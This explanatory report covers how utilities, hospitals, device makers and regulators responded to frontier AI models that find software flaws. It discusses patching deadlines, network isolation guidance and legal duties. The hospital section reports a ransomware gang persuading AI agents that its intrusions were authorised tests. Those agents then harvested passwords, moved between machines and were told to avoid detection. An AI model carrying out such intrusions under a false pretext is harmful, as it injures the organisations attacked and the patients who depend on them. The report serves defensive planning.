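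Regulators approved a new version of the standard shortly before Mythos Preview appeared, but it will not change the time limits. FERC, the US energy regulator, approved CIP-007-7.1 with other revised standards in its March order, *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026). The revised standards take effect on 1 July 2028, although utilities may adopt them earlier, according to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter August 2026* (2026). NERC's *CIP-007-7*, the text of the new version before minor corrections, keeps both 35-day steps.

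The same order shows how much the rules have to accommodate old equipment. Since 2008, utilities have been able to apply for exceptions to some security requirements so they don't have to scrap long-lived machines that can't comply. The new standards let a utility decide for itself that a device cannot meet certain requirements, as long as it protects the device in some other way. FERC worried that nobody could see how often this happened, so it told NERC to set criteria and make utilities report when they use the exception.

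### Keeping attackers out of equipment that can't be patched

Lior Frenkel, chief executive of the industrial security company Waterfall Security, argued in *Mythos, Zero Days and OT Cybersecurity* that faster patching was the wrong goal for most control systems. Frenkel wrote that a patch fixes only a known flaw while AI models keep finding unknown ones, so even a utility that could install every patch instantly would be vulnerable to the next zero-day.

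Frenkel thought there was a precedent for large numbers of new flaws. More than a decade ago, fuzzers, which are automated tools that feed programs malformed data, also found a surge of flaws in industrial equipment. In Frenkel's view, models now find more flaws than fuzzers did, combine minor ones into serious attacks, and automate more of the work that follows.

Frenkel proposes protecting the boundary between the office and control networks with hardware called a unidirectional gateway. A firewall runs software, so an attacker with the right zero-day can take it over and let traffic through. A unidirectional gateway can physically send data only one way, usually from the control network to the office. Managers can still see how much power a plant is producing, but an intruder in the office network can't send commands back through the gateway.

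Waterfall sells these gateways, and Frenkel's claim covers only network attacks that try to cross that boundary. The gateways do not stop an infected USB stick or a vendor's laptop that someone plugs in on the protected side. A control centre also cannot use a one-way link to a substation if it needs to receive measurements and send commands over the same connection. Remote engineers would need another way in, and each such exception brings back some of the risk. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends considering one-way devices, but warns that a badly installed one can disrupt operations.

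Solsona Zea and colleagues reached a similar conclusion without relying on a single product. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, had responded to Mythos in April with eleven priority actions, including preparing for continuous patching. The three consultants judged continuous patching impossible in plants that still run Windows XP and may shut down for maintenance only once a year. They thought the greatest danger was a flat network, with few internal barriers, because an attacker who gets into one machine can reach the rest.

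They recommended dividing the network by what each part controls and blocking all unapproved traffic between the parts. Remote users would connect through a single guarded entry point, and each session would be time-limited and recorded. The control network would have its own login directory, so a stolen office password would not work there. Since some machines will remain vulnerable whatever the owner does, they also wanted tested backups that an attacker cannot alter.

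Some of their evidence about Mythos is shaky. They call it a model built specifically to find vulnerabilities, which Anthropic denies, and cite a 72% success rate for its exploits. That figure matches the Firefox test, from which a plant owner can learn very little about controllers. But their advice doesn't depend on this evidence, because by their own account Mythos changes only how soon plants need these protections.

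They also identified a problem with Larson's recommendation to automate threat response on both office and control networks. When software cuts off a suspicious office laptop, an employee loses an hour or two. Cutting off a controller in a plant could stop production or shut down a reactor, so people who understand the process need to be involved in the decision. Detection is a safer use of AI there, although the consultants say the software must first spend weeks learning each site's normal traffic.

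Dragos also had a commercial interest but was more restrained. It described Glasswing as adding a new tool to its existing research into industrial vulnerabilities, not replacing that research. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, had commented on the new NERC standards before the Mythos announcement. FERC recorded in March that the institute supported them partly because running several isolated virtual machines on one computer can make systems easier to separate.

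Utilities still want to fix flaws quickly. Michael Coe of the American Public Power Association, which represents local utilities, told S&P Global (2026) that patches and other mitigations would have to come as quickly as AI finds the flaws. His statement was also a request to the government, which in July announced a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle to send defenders prioritised information about threats and fixes. Coe's position is compatible with what the specialists said, as long as "other mitigations" include closing a connection when no patch is ready.

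### Planning for an attacker already inside

On 5 May, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) launched CI Fortify, the main US government guidance of that spring. In it, CISA asks operators of critical infrastructure to prepare for a crisis in which the barriers have already failed. As Cybersecurity Dive reported, operators should assume that internet, telephone and vendor connections will be unreliable and that attackers "will have some access to the OT network".

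CISA modelled the guidance on Australian advice from 2025. Its main concern was that China might sabotage Western infrastructure during a conflict over Taiwan, and it was not responding to Mythos. The guidance is still relevant to AI-enabled attacks because it does not depend on how the attacker got in. An operator who can run a substation safely with its outside connections cut is better off whether the intruder used an AI-built exploit or a stolen password.

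CI Fortify has two goals, isolation and recovery. For isolation, a utility works out which customers it must keep supplying, such as a nearby military base, and what equipment that requires. It then prepares to run that equipment without outside connections for weeks or months. For recovery, it documents its systems, backs up important files and practises replacing broken components or switching to manual operation.

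In July, CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate published more detailed instructions with other agencies. Their example is a fictitious electricity transmission company that disconnects in five stages:

1. It stops remote workers from reaching the control systems.
2. It stops remote access from inside its own offices.
3. It cuts every connection between the control systems and other networks.
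4. It cuts less important links with other organisations' control systems.
5. It isolates its vital systems completely.

The company decides in advance what will trigger each stage, so that nobody has to debate it during an attack. The early stages are relatively easy and close the routes that an intruder in the office network would probably try first. The last stage is much harder, because staff may have to do the computers' work by hand and coordinate with neighbouring utilities without the usual data links. The agencies recommend testing the isolation of all vital systems together, because a test of only a few may miss something they depend on.

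Many utilities could not isolate their control systems quickly. Full physical isolation means the systems share no switches, routers or computers with other networks. The agencies say that software settings that divide a shared network offer only minimal protection and should be temporary. A utility whose substations are spread over a large area may have to keep using a telephone company's lines. If so, it should encrypt the traffic with dedicated devices and treat the lines as hostile.

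Isolation also makes patching harder. The agencies list "systems falling out of patch" among its risks, along with infected USB sticks. Staff may need USB sticks to move files once the network is gone. A substation cut off for three months may reconnect with three months of known flaws still unpatched. An attacker who can build an exploit in a day could exploit those flaws in the first hours after reconnection, so a utility would do well to plan its updates before restoring the links.

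Duncan Greatwood, chief executive of the security company Xage, raised a different objection in SecurityWeek. He said attackers often move through trusted connections or use stolen passwords long before anyone declares a crisis, so isolation is not enough without controls inside the network. Xage has a commercial interest in this argument, but an emergency plan does have a real weakness, because someone has to notice the attack before they can disconnect anything. Frenkel's gateway avoids this problem because it is already in place, but it doesn't help against an attacker who is already on the control side.

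CI Fortify is voluntary, and CISA may struggle to help everyone who wants to follow it. The agency has begun assessing individual operators in a pilot that relies heavily on its regional offices, which have lost many staff to layoffs, retirements and forced relocations. It has permission to hire 329 people across the agency and says the regional teams are a high priority.

### Attacks since April

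The incidents and warnings made public since April do not show whether anyone has used a Mythos-class model against a power grid. In April, CISA warned utilities and other operators that groups linked to Iran might try to exploit their control technology. In July, CISA and other agencies warned that Russian attackers were targeting vulnerable network devices in several sectors, including energy. As S&P Global describes them, neither warning attributed the activity to AI. Coe said models were enabling attacks in days or weeks instead of months or years, but gave no example involving a grid.

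Waterfall's *Insight Center für OT-Cybersicherheit* previews its December webinar on the year's most important industrial attacks. The preview lists two medical manufacturers, a dairy company and several port shutdowns, but no power grid. This omission is weak evidence because the preview is a short advertisement rather than a survey of incidents.

Something closer to what Larson feared happened in December 2025, before Mythos Preview was available, when a group that Dragos calls Electrum attacked Polish energy infrastructure. Dragos described it as the first major cyberattack on distributed energy resources, the small generators and batteries, such as wind and solar sites, spread across a grid. The group's techniques overlap with those of Sandworm, a Russian military intelligence unit. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Preparation, Not Prediction* (2026), which summarises Dragos's yearly review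 for utilities, says the most notable development was that attackers were steadily getting better at what they already did, rather than inventing entirely new threats.

AI could contribute to that improvement without leaving an obvious trace. A utility that investigates a break-in can often recover the exploit, but it may not be able to tell from the code whether a person or a model wrote it. In October, Waterfall Security's *OT Insights Center* highlighted PHP2Shell, a case in which it says frontier AI turned long-known, hard-to-exploit flaws into real attacks. It was not a grid attack, but utilities keep equipment for decades, and that equipment commonly has old flaws that were once too difficult to be worth exploiting.

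## What did it mean for hospitals and medical devices?

Hospitals, like utilities, run old equipment that they can't easily switch off. They have even less control over software fixes, because a medical device's manufacturer usually has to write and test them. Health-security bodies responded to Mythos Preview partly by urging hospitals to patch faster. Faster patching makes sense for ordinary computers, but limiting what an intruder can reach would probably do more to protect many devices. In the best-documented AI-assisted ransomware attacks since April, the AI agents started from logins that criminals had already stolen.

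### The Health-ISAC bulletin

The sector's main warning came on 12 May from Health-ISAC and Quest Diagnostics, an American laboratory company. Their bulletin, *Claude Mythos and its Health Sector Implications* (2026), said Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-days by itself and let non-experts carry out complex attacks. The bulletin also forecast that Chinese companies would match the model within 6 to 12 months.

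*Anthropic's Mythos could amplify healthcare cyberattacks* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that the bulletin's main practical concern is that attackers with AI could exploit flaws much sooner after discovering them, so hospitals would have to patch and respond faster. *Health-ISAC* (TechTarget) adds that health care was already vulnerable because it relies on old systems and an attack can harm patients.

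The evidence in these accounts comes from Anthropic and AISI, and none of it involves medical equipment. The claim about non-experts seems to rest on Anthropic's overnight trial with its own engineers, who might do better than a typical criminal.

Denise Anderson, Health-ISAC's chief executive, gave the most specific advice. In Health-ISAC's *Mythos-Like AI Tools Raising Healthcare Cyber Stakes*, she said security teams would need to patch faster and plan how to take devices offline for patching. She called outside suppliers and old systems the biggest risk. She said hospitals should replace old systems where possible and use compensating controls where they can't.

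Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's chief security officer, was more worried about several hospitals failing at once. Ambulances can go to another hospital when one loses its computers, but if every hospital in a region is down, patients may have nowhere nearby to go. The organisation's *Mythos and Like AI Tools Raise Stakes for Healthcare Cyber* quotes Weiss as saying that Mythos-class tools could cut the time defenders have from months or days to hours or minutes.

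### Why repairs take so long

Hospitals take an average of 491 days to apply critical security updates to their equipment, according to Hodson (2026), in *Siemens Healthineers Receives ARPA-H Contract to Boost Cyber Resilience in Healthcare Devices*. Security teams often lack the staff to install every update, and clinicians delay some for fear of disrupting their work. The 491-day figure comes from a company announcement about a $6.9 million project to schedule updates better, so it may not be neutral. It is far longer than Verizon's 43-day median for patching across all industries, although an average and a median are not strictly comparable.

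If the 491-day figure is roughly right, building an exploit in one day instead of two weeks adds less than 3% to the time an attacker has to use it. Halving the hospital's patching time would matter more, but would still leave the device vulnerable for eight months. As with other obscure software, the lower cost of building exploits is probably a greater danger than the increased speed.

Hospitals are slow to patch some equipment because patients are using it. A hospital can restart an office laptop at lunchtime, but before updating a ventilator it has to find a substitute or wait until the patient no longer needs it. A scanner may be free at night, but the technicians who can update it may not be at work. Other devices won't get a patch because they run operating systems that are no longer supported.

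Hospitals also depend on suppliers whose security they don't control. The American Hospital Association (AHA) (2025) said in a review of that year's attacks that over 80% of stolen health records had come from vendors, insurers and other organisations outside hospitals. The 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, whose systems many American hospitals rely on for payments, disrupted providers across the country. DHInsights' *What could Claude Mythos mean for healthcare cyber risks?* (2026) points out that the attackers got in through a system without multifactor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity as well as a password. Hospitals could have lost the payment service even if they had patched all their own devices.

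### One flaw in an infusion pump

An infusion pump pushes a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. Many hospitals connect their pumps to a server that sends them a drug library, a list of medicines with safe dose limits. Suppose that a researcher finds a flaw in the encryption library that one model of pump uses for this connection. Even if everyone cooperates, a lot of people have to act before the pump beside a patient's bed is safe:

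| Step | Who must act | What can cause delay |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the encryption library and publish the patch | The library's maintainers | They may be volunteers with many other reports to handle |
| Work out which pumps contain the library | The pump manufacturer | Its list of software components may be incomplete |
| Build the pump update and check that doses are still correct | The pump manufacturer | Safety testing, and sometimes a new submission to the regulator |
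| Warn hospitals and supply the update | The pump manufacturer | It may have out-of-date contacts or too few technicians |
| Find the affected pumps and restrict their connections | The hospital's equipment and network staff | Pumps move between wards, and records may be wrong |
| Take each pump out of use, update it and test it | Ward staff and equipment engineers | Patients are using the pumps, and spares are limited |

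An attacker who can turn the library's patch into an exploit in a day could have the exploit before the manufacturer has identified the affected pumps. The attacker would still have to reach a pump over the hospital network and adapt the exploit to the pump's hardware.

Anderson's advice applies mainly to the steps a hospital controls. A hospital with 600 pumps that can spare 30 each working day would need 20 working days to update them all by hand. More spare pumps, or pumps that install updates wirelessly, would shorten that, but neither would help during the months when the manufacturer has no update to offer.

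During those months, the hospital can disconnect the pumps from the network. The pumps can still deliver drugs, but staff may have to update dose limits and copy readings into records by hand. MedDeviceGuide, a reference site on device regulation, describes a 2024 case in which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advised users to disconnect a heart pump controller from their network until a security fix was available. In another case, a patch for equipment from the Chinese manufacturer Contec made it safer by disabling its networking. Cotton (2026), a US senator's letter to the FDA, identifies the Contec product as a networked patient monitor. A monitor loses more than a drug pump does without a network, because it can't send a patient's heart rate to the nurses' station and staff have to check it at the bedside.

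### What the FDA requires

US law requires medical device manufacturers to plan for security flaws but does not set a deadline in days for fixing them. The main provision is section 524B, which Congress added to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022. AHA's *FDA updates cybersecurity guidance for medical device makers* (2023) explains that the section covers "cyber devices", which can connect to the internet and be vulnerable to attack.

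According to Blue Goat Cyber, a consultancy for device makers, a manufacturer applying to sell a covered device must by law have a plan for handling vulnerabilities after sale, processes for securing the device and supplying patches, and a list of the device's software components. The pump manufacturer would use that list to find out which models contain the faulty library. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2025) says manufacturers must supply patches either on a regular schedule or as soon as possible, depending on how serious the flaw is.

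The FDA published its current guidance, FDA (2026), in February to replace the 2025 version. The testing organisation NSF, in *FDA Updates Cybersecurity Guidance* (2026), says the new version adds no technical security requirements and mostly aligns the text with new quality management rules. The FDA also recommends that manufacturers design devices so that they can be patched promptly, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Manufacturers don't have to follow the guidance if they can justify another way of meeting the law.

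A patch can bring extra regulatory work. Morgan Lewis notes that some updates require the manufacturer to report a correction or possible patient harm to the FDA, and that a software change may require a new submission before release. The FDA has long said that it usually doesn't need to review changes made only to strengthen security, so regulation is probably a smaller obstacle than hospital staff sometimes assume. But the manufacturer still has to show that the pump delivers the right dose after the change.

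The biggest gap concerns old devices. Morgan Lewis found that the 2025 guidance did not explain how devices that can no longer take patches could comply with section 524B. NSF reports that the February version has no new technical requirements, so the gap probably remains. Section 524B governs manufacturers and sets no deadline for hospitals to install patches, whereas NERC's rule gives utilities 35 days to install a patch or make a plan. Hospitals' duties come mainly from other laws, such as the health-privacy law HIPAA.

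### The Cobalt Strike comparison

Health-ISAC feared that criminals could misuse Mythos Preview as they had Cobalt Strike, a commercial program that security teams have used since 2012 to rehearse intrusions. A tester installs software on a computer inside the network that collects commands from the tester's server and sends back what it finds. Criminals obtained copies of Cobalt Strike and used them in the same way against hospitals and other organisations.

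The US health department's *Abuse of Legitimate Security Tools and the HPH* (2022), published a decade after Cobalt Strike's release, warned that attackers were misusing it, a newer rival called Brute Ratel, and everyday administration tools. The department did not tell hospitals to avoid these tools, because defenders had good reasons to use them. According to TechTarget, the first meaningful progress against the abuse came in 2023, when Health-ISAC, Microsoft and Cobalt Strike's owner, Fortra, worked together to seize domains that criminals were using.

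The comparison with Cobalt Strike shows how a defensive tool can end up helping attackers and how long a remedy can take, but it is less useful for predicting what will happen with Mythos Preview. A copy of Cobalt Strike runs on any suitable computer without Fortra's permission, so Fortra can refuse new customers but can't switch off the copies that criminals already have. The 2023 action targeted the addresses through which criminals controlled those copies. Mythos Preview runs on computers that Anthropic and its partners control, so Anthropic can monitor use, close accounts or withdraw the model. It could also shut out the people who reportedly gained unauthorised access, though that wouldn't stop them from using the model if they had also stolen its weights.

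Monitoring only helps if the provider recognises an attack, which is hard because a legitimate security test looks much the same. *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the gang behind the Aur0ra ransomware took advantage of this by telling AI models that its intrusions were authorised tests. In late August, the security company Sophos recovered records from the coding assistant Cursor that showed the gang giving AI agents stolen logins, targets and goals. The gang used models from Anthropic, xAI and Moonshot as well as Cursor's own.

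The agents mapped the victims' networks, searched files and backups for passwords, and moved between machines with little human direction. In some networks they gained control of the system that manages everyone's accounts, and the gang later named three of those victims on its leak site. People still handled the original break-ins and launched the ransomware. They also worried about getting caught, and one told an agent to stop guessing administrators' passwords and try something less likely to be detected. AISI's undefended test networks did not reproduce this pressure to avoid detection.

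The gang did not need a Mythos-class model for this. In a separate analysis, Gambit Security mentions an agent running Claude 4.5 Sonnet, an older and weaker model. The case also shows that a provider that can withdraw a hosted model may still not act before criminals have used it.

Open-weight models fit the Cobalt Strike comparison much better, since their developers can't withdraw downloaded copies either. The problem is worse in one respect, because Cobalt Strike mostly helps an intruder who is already inside a network, while a Mythos-class model can also look for a way in. Investigators could still seize the servers that control infected hospital computers, as they did in 2023, but the attackers would keep the model and could set up new servers. Health-ISAC's warning therefore applies more to strong downloadable models, such as the one Moonshot published in November, than to Anthropic's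 restricted release.

### What hospital leaders wanted

Jason Elrod, the security chief of the American hospital group MultiCare, told DHInsights that neither health care nor most other critical infrastructure was ready for the speed of what was coming. He did not think hospitals could solve the problem by patching: "I cannot make all my vulnerable systems invulnerable." Instead, he proposed making flaws harder to exploit and limiting the damage when someone succeeds. For example, if a hospital's network allows infusion pumps to communicate only with their own server, an intruder on a receptionist's computer can't attack the pumps directly, even if they still have the flaw.

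This seems the more realistic approach for old devices, but a hospital can't apply it exactly as an office would. In *If you can't patch a medical device, change everything around it*, Zorz (2026) interviewed Davy Preuveneers of the Belgian university KU Leuven, who compared hospitals with banks, which can slow customers down with extra checks. A hospital may leave ward computers logged in for a whole shift, and its "break-glass" access lets a clinician open a record in an emergency and explain later. Both practices help an intruder with a stolen login, but removing them could delay urgent treatment. Preuveneers warned that staff work around controls that get in their way.

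Money was another obstacle. Elrod said that the contest between attackers and defenders would keep producing new tools that hospitals couldn't afford, and Weiss said that hospital security chiefs usually complain about a lack of resources. In August, *Experts say healthcare faces cybersecurity crisis* (Geller, 2026) reported that specialists also blamed regulatory failures and industry consolidation. A single attack can do more damage when many hospitals depend on the same company.

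Some executives wanted hospitals to have a say in how AI companies handled the model. Sha Edathumparampil, the digital chief of Baptist Health South Florida, said health systems needed to be "at the table" with AI labs and security firms, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems push to be ‘at the table’ on Anthropic’s Mythos*. Anthropic extended Glasswing to some health organisations on 2 June. Hospital leaders were encouraged, according to *Health systems said to welcome Anthropic cybersecurity collaboration* (2026), a Becker's article reposted on the Awesome Capital blog.

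More practical help was still being prepared that summer. The Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, set up a team to write playbooks on using frontier models and defending against them, according to Hughes (2026), in *CHAI creates work group to counter frontier AI model cybersecurity risks*. NIST asked for ideas on rebuilding the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's catalogue of known security flaws. Health-ISAC's *Hacking Healthcare* (2026) says one reason was that AI can combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. A hospital that fixes only the flaws rated most severe could remain vulnerable to such an attack.

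### Attacks since April

Criminals were already attacking health care heavily before Mythos Preview. AHA (2026) reports that the FBI counted 460 ransomware attacks on American health care in 2025, far more than on any other critical infrastructure sector. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its AI coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health-care providers, and threaten to publish it unless they paid.

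It is harder to tell how much AI has contributed to attacks on hospitals since April. Markovic's account of Aur0ra does not identify the victims' industries. In November, the security company Bitdefender described another ransomware attack carried out partly by a person and partly by an AI agent, the first such attack it had investigated. The victims were European schools, according to Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools*.

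Several attacks on health care relied on deceiving people. *Threat groups ramp up social-engineering attacks against healthcare sector* (Jones, 2026) reported in September that hackers linked to well-known criminal groups had been tricking workers over the phone into giving up their logins, which patching infusion pumps would not have prevented.

AHA's *Cyber Threat Intelligence, Alerts and Reports* lists two more cases from early November. US agencies warned of attacks on refrigeration and cold-chain monitoring systems, including some in health care, and French media reported an alleged attack on the national blood service. AHA's summaries do not mention AI in either case. Hospitals also depend on equipment that is not usually considered a medical device. A failed refrigerator, for example, can ruin vaccines or blood.

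In Poland, health care accounted for about one in five serious cyber incidents by November, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Nie tylko kradzież danych* (2026). The newspaper warned that attackers might tamper with ventilators and pacemakers, but until then the harm had been leaked data.

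## Does the law already require organisations to prepare?

American law probably requires many organisations to consider AI-enabled attacks when they assess their risks, but it seldom sets a deadline for installing patches. Laws on health, financial and personal data already require them to guard against threats they can reasonably expect, and after April 2026 few security chiefs could claim they had no warning. Regulators have since urged faster patching, but the clearest new deadline, three days for the most dangerous flaws, directly binds only US federal agencies.

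### The argument from foreseeability

Lawyers at Epstein Becker Green, an American firm with health-care and technology clients, made the case for acting at once in two articles. The first, the National Law Review's *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026), appeared on 28 April and gave particular attention to health care. The second, the National Law Review's *Critical Infrastructure at Risk* (2026), followed on 1 May and applied much the same text to critical infrastructure in general. The argument has four steps:

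1. Existing laws require organisations to act reasonably against threats they can anticipate.
2. Attackers have already used AI to find and exploit vulnerabilities, so organisations can anticipate more such attacks.
3. Risk assessments should therefore cover these attacks, and organisations should take reasonable steps against them.
4. Those that wait may have to explain to regulators, plaintiffs and patients why they ignored clear warnings.

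The wording is more cautious than the headlines. On HIPAA, the lawyers wrote that organisations "should consider" AI-assisted exploitation in their risk analyses because regulators "will likely expect" reasonable preparation. This is a prediction, and they cited no regulator that had taken this position. The May article omits the HIPAA sentence.

The lawyers' evidence for the second step is mixed. The strongest is a hacking campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, in which an AI agent carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work, including finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. They also cite 22,000 complaints to the FBI in 2025 that contained "AI-related information", with losses of nearly $900 million, but they don't say how many involved software flaws rather than, for example, faked voices on the phone.

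Still, one well-documented campaign may be enough to make a threat foreseeable, and more evidence soon followed. In May, Google said it had for the first time identified an attacker using an AI-developed exploit against an unpublished vulnerability, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Frontier AI Cyber Risks, Heightened Cyber Threat Environments* (2026).

### What the four laws require

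HIPAA's Security Rule covers electronic patient information held by health-care organisations and their contractors. Its general rules, set out in eCFR's *Security standards*, require them to "protect against any reasonably anticipated threats or hazards" to that information. When choosing protections, they must consider their size and capabilities, existing technology, the cost, and how likely and serious the risk is. They must also revise their protections as needed to keep them reasonable. A hospital that learns attacks have become more likely therefore has a legal reason to review its protections, but it may still weigh the cost of changing them.

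The US health department (HHS) applied this to patching in a January 2026 newsletter, before Mythos Preview existed. HHS wrote that unpatched software belongs in the required risk analysis, and that organisations should patch or take other measures until the risk is at a "reasonable and appropriate level". It accepted that some old systems will never get a patch and suggested other protections for them, such as removing unneeded software. It set no deadline for patching. The rule protects information rather than equipment, so it may not cover an attack that stops an infusion pump without affecting patient records.

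New York's SHIELD Act applies to any business that holds private information about the state's residents. The text of the act, published as the New York State Senate's *Data security protections*, lists what a reasonable security programme includes, such as identifying "reasonably foreseeable" risks, adjusting to new circumstances and requiring suppliers by contract to maintain safeguards. Warshaw Burstein's *Data Breach Liability in New York* points out that the act does not define "reasonable" precisely.

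The SHIELD Act adds less for hospitals and banks than the two articles suggest. A hospital that complies with HIPAA, or a bank that complies with the financial rules below, automatically meets the act's security requirement. The state attorney general can seek penalties under the act, but individuals cannot sue under it.

The New York Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) has a more detailed rule for the banks, insurers and other financial companies it licenses. They must test their systems with simulated attacks at least once a year, scan for vulnerabilities and "timely remediate" what they find, starting with the greatest risks, according to Justia's *Vulnerability management*. The rule also requires them to update their risk assessments every year and whenever a change in technology materially changes their cyber risk, according to Justia's *Risk Assessment*. This duty to reassess is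 the best legal support for the third step of the argument, because it does not depend on anyone's view of what is reasonable.

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act's Safeguards Rule requires US financial institutions to have a written security programme. The programme must protect customer information against anticipated threats and suit the institution's size and complexity (*Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information*, Federal Register, 2021).

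### Steps, records and supplier contracts

Epstein Becker Green's lawyers recommended seven steps:

- keep a written security programme that covers AI-related threats
- check whether deepfakes could defeat biometric logins and other identity checks
- pay for AI tools that find and respond to vulnerabilities
- revise incident plans for attacks that AI agents carry out by themselves
- train staff to recognise AI-assisted deception
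- hire security specialists who can also document the organisation's decisions
- review contracts with suppliers

None of these steps is to patch faster, although the lawyers suggest elsewhere in both articles that current patching may be too slow. Keeping records may help most in a legal dispute. Some of HIPAA's specific measures are "addressable", which means an organisation may decide against one if it records why the measure would be unreasonable and adopts an equivalent where reasonable. A hospital could defend leaving a scanner unpatched in a similar way, by showing that it had assessed the flaw, found no patch and isolated the machine. This would be much harder if it wrote the explanation after a breach.

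For supplier contracts, the lawyers recommended looking at what the supplier promises about AI-related security, when it must report a breach and who pays for the damage. Many contracts promise only "reasonable" patching. Another American law firm, Fisher Phillips, warned in *6 Cybersecurity Steps You Should Take After Anthropic’s Claude Mythos* that this wording may not be enforceable now that AI tools can exploit vulnerabilities within hours.

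Suppose a clinic's software supplier promises to install critical patches within a reasonable time. It installs one after 30 days, but an attacker got in on day 3. The clinic says that 30 days is far too long when an exploit takes a day to build. The supplier replies that the median organisation in Verizon's data took 43 days. Both have a case. Neither side knows beforehand what "reasonable" means, and that is probably a bigger problem than whether the promise can be enforced.

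A clearer contract would set a patching deadline in days for each level of severity and define when the count begins. It would also specify what the supplier must do in the meantime if it can't patch safely. That last term may matter most for medical devices, since a manufacturer can't promise to finish safety tests in three days.

Fisher Phillips also advised checking security warranties, liability limits and whether insurance covers attacks that AI carries out. A supplier's promise to pay for a breach is worth little to a hospital if another clause caps the supplier's liability at one year's fees.

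### Weeks or minutes

Lawyers at Skadden, a large international firm, went further. Simon, Ridgway and colleagues wrote in *What Next-Gen AI Tools Mean for European and US Cybersecurity*, a memo of 24 April, that patching cycles measured in weeks instead of minutes "may no longer be sufficient". In June, Simon, Silverstein and colleagues (2026) put it more firmly in *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery*, writing that such cycles were "unlikely to satisfy" what regulators, customers and business partners would come to expect.

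The European duties they summarise are stricter than the American ones in some respects, but the fixed times are for reporting, not for repairs:

| EU law | Who it covers | Duty to deal with flaws | Time to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected products | Have no known exploitable vulnerabilities, and fix new ones "without delay" | 24 hours for a vulnerability that attackers are using |
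| NIS2 Directive | Essential and important services | Have policies for handling vulnerabilities | 24 hours for a significant incident |
| Digital Operational Resilience Act | Financial companies | Have policies for vulnerabilities and patches | 24 hours for a major incident |
| General Data Protection Regulation | Anyone who processes personal data | Take "appropriate" security measures | 72 hours for a breach of personal data |

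A company could report an attack on time and still argue that a safe repair needed three weeks. Its directors would have good reason to keep evidence for that argument, because NIS2 can hold them personally liable for failures to manage cyber risk.

Patching within "minutes" seems exaggerated as a general standard. A browser can update itself that fast, but a power company has to test patches for its control software first. Neither memo names a regulator that had asked for anything similar.

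The Skadden lawyers are more convincing on the cost of losing a lawsuit. The California Consumer Privacy Act lets individuals sue when a business's unreasonable security exposes their personal information, and sets damages of $100 to $750 per person per incident. A breach affecting a million people could cost $100 million to $750 million. The damages apply only to information the business had not encrypted or redacted, so encryption might reduce this risk more than faster patching would.

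The June memo also predicts that plaintiffs will point to AI security tools as evidence of what a reasonable company would have used, and that companies will struggle to excuse themselves by calling the threat new. It cites no court ruling on either point.

### What makes a delay unreasonable

An organisation that delays preparing for a foreseeable threat is not necessarily breaking the law. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, studied how the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, had judged security in earlier cases. According to *“Reasonable” Cybersecurity in Forty-Seven Cases* (2024), by the think tank's Cyber Statecraft Initiative, the FTC considered whether a threat was foreseeable, based on expert warnings, industry practice and earlier attacks. The agency also considered whether a remedy was available and what it cost.

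Epstein Becker Green's argument is strong on foreseeability, since every public warning about Mythos-class models makes it harder for an organisation to plead ignorance. It is much weaker on the burden of taking precautions, which differs between organisations. A bank that could have restarted a server overnight would struggle to justify a two-month delay, but a hospital may have had no patch to install, or no spare ventilator to use while it installed one.

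Other organisations' practices also matter, and for now they help the defence of slow patchers such as the clinic's supplier. That defence may weaken if large banks and cloud companies cut their patching times to a few days and regulators start comparing everyone else with them.

Law firms also gain when clients believe that the law has suddenly become stricter, and Skadden's memos carry a notice that some state laws treat them as advertising. Epstein Becker Green's main claim follows fairly directly from the text of the rules, but this commercial interest is a reason to doubt claims that go beyond the text, such as the one about "minutes". Not every firm has encouraged the strictest reading, as the response to a new federal patching deadline showed.

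### Regulators since April

The NYDFS came closest to adopting Epstein Becker Green's position. On 21 May it sent two letters to the companies it regulates. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, it advised them to update their risk assessments for AI-related threats, find ways to fix known vulnerabilities sooner, and tell suppliers exactly what they must fix. The department did not set a deadline in days and wrote that its guidance "does not establish new legal requirements".

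Lawyers still expected it to have consequences. Alvarez, Gaul and colleagues (2026), in *NYDFS Issues Two Industry Letters Addressing Heightened Cybersecurity Risks*, read the letters as a sign that the department expects concrete steps. Davis Wright Tremaine thought examiners would probably ask whether a company had shortened its patching times. The strictest reading, in Security Boulevard's *NYDFS to Financial Sector* (2026), is that the new AI capabilities change what counts as reasonable under existing law, though this is the commentator's interpretation and not the department's wording. Even so, a New York bank that has not reconsidered its risk assessment since April would be in a weak position, because a material change in risk triggers the duty to update the assessment, and the department has told banks that frontier models may materially change the threat.

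Health regulators have done less. On 8 April, the day after Anthropic's announcement but probably by coincidence, the office that enforces HIPAA released a training video. Mintz's *OCR Video Emphasizes Ongoing Risk Management Under the HIPAA Security Rule* (2026) describes the video as a warning that managing risk is a continuing duty.

The health department had also planned to finish a major revision of the Security Rule in May, but it postponed that to July 2027 and moved the project to its list of long-term actions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026). Hospitals will therefore have to work with the older, flexible rule for some time. The revision might not have removed the uncertainty anyway. The EHR Association, a trade group for makers of health-record software, complains in *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026) that the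 draft would require encryption to meet "prevailing" standards without naming any, which would leave organisations to guess what compliance means.

Federal agencies did get a deadline. On 10 June, CISA (2026) issued a directive that ranks flaws by four questions:

- Can outsiders reach the affected system?
- Are attackers already using the flaw?
- Can they automate the attack?
- How much control would it give them?

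An agency has three days to fix a flaw that meets all four criteria, and must then check whether someone has already broken in. Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to start meeting these timelines.

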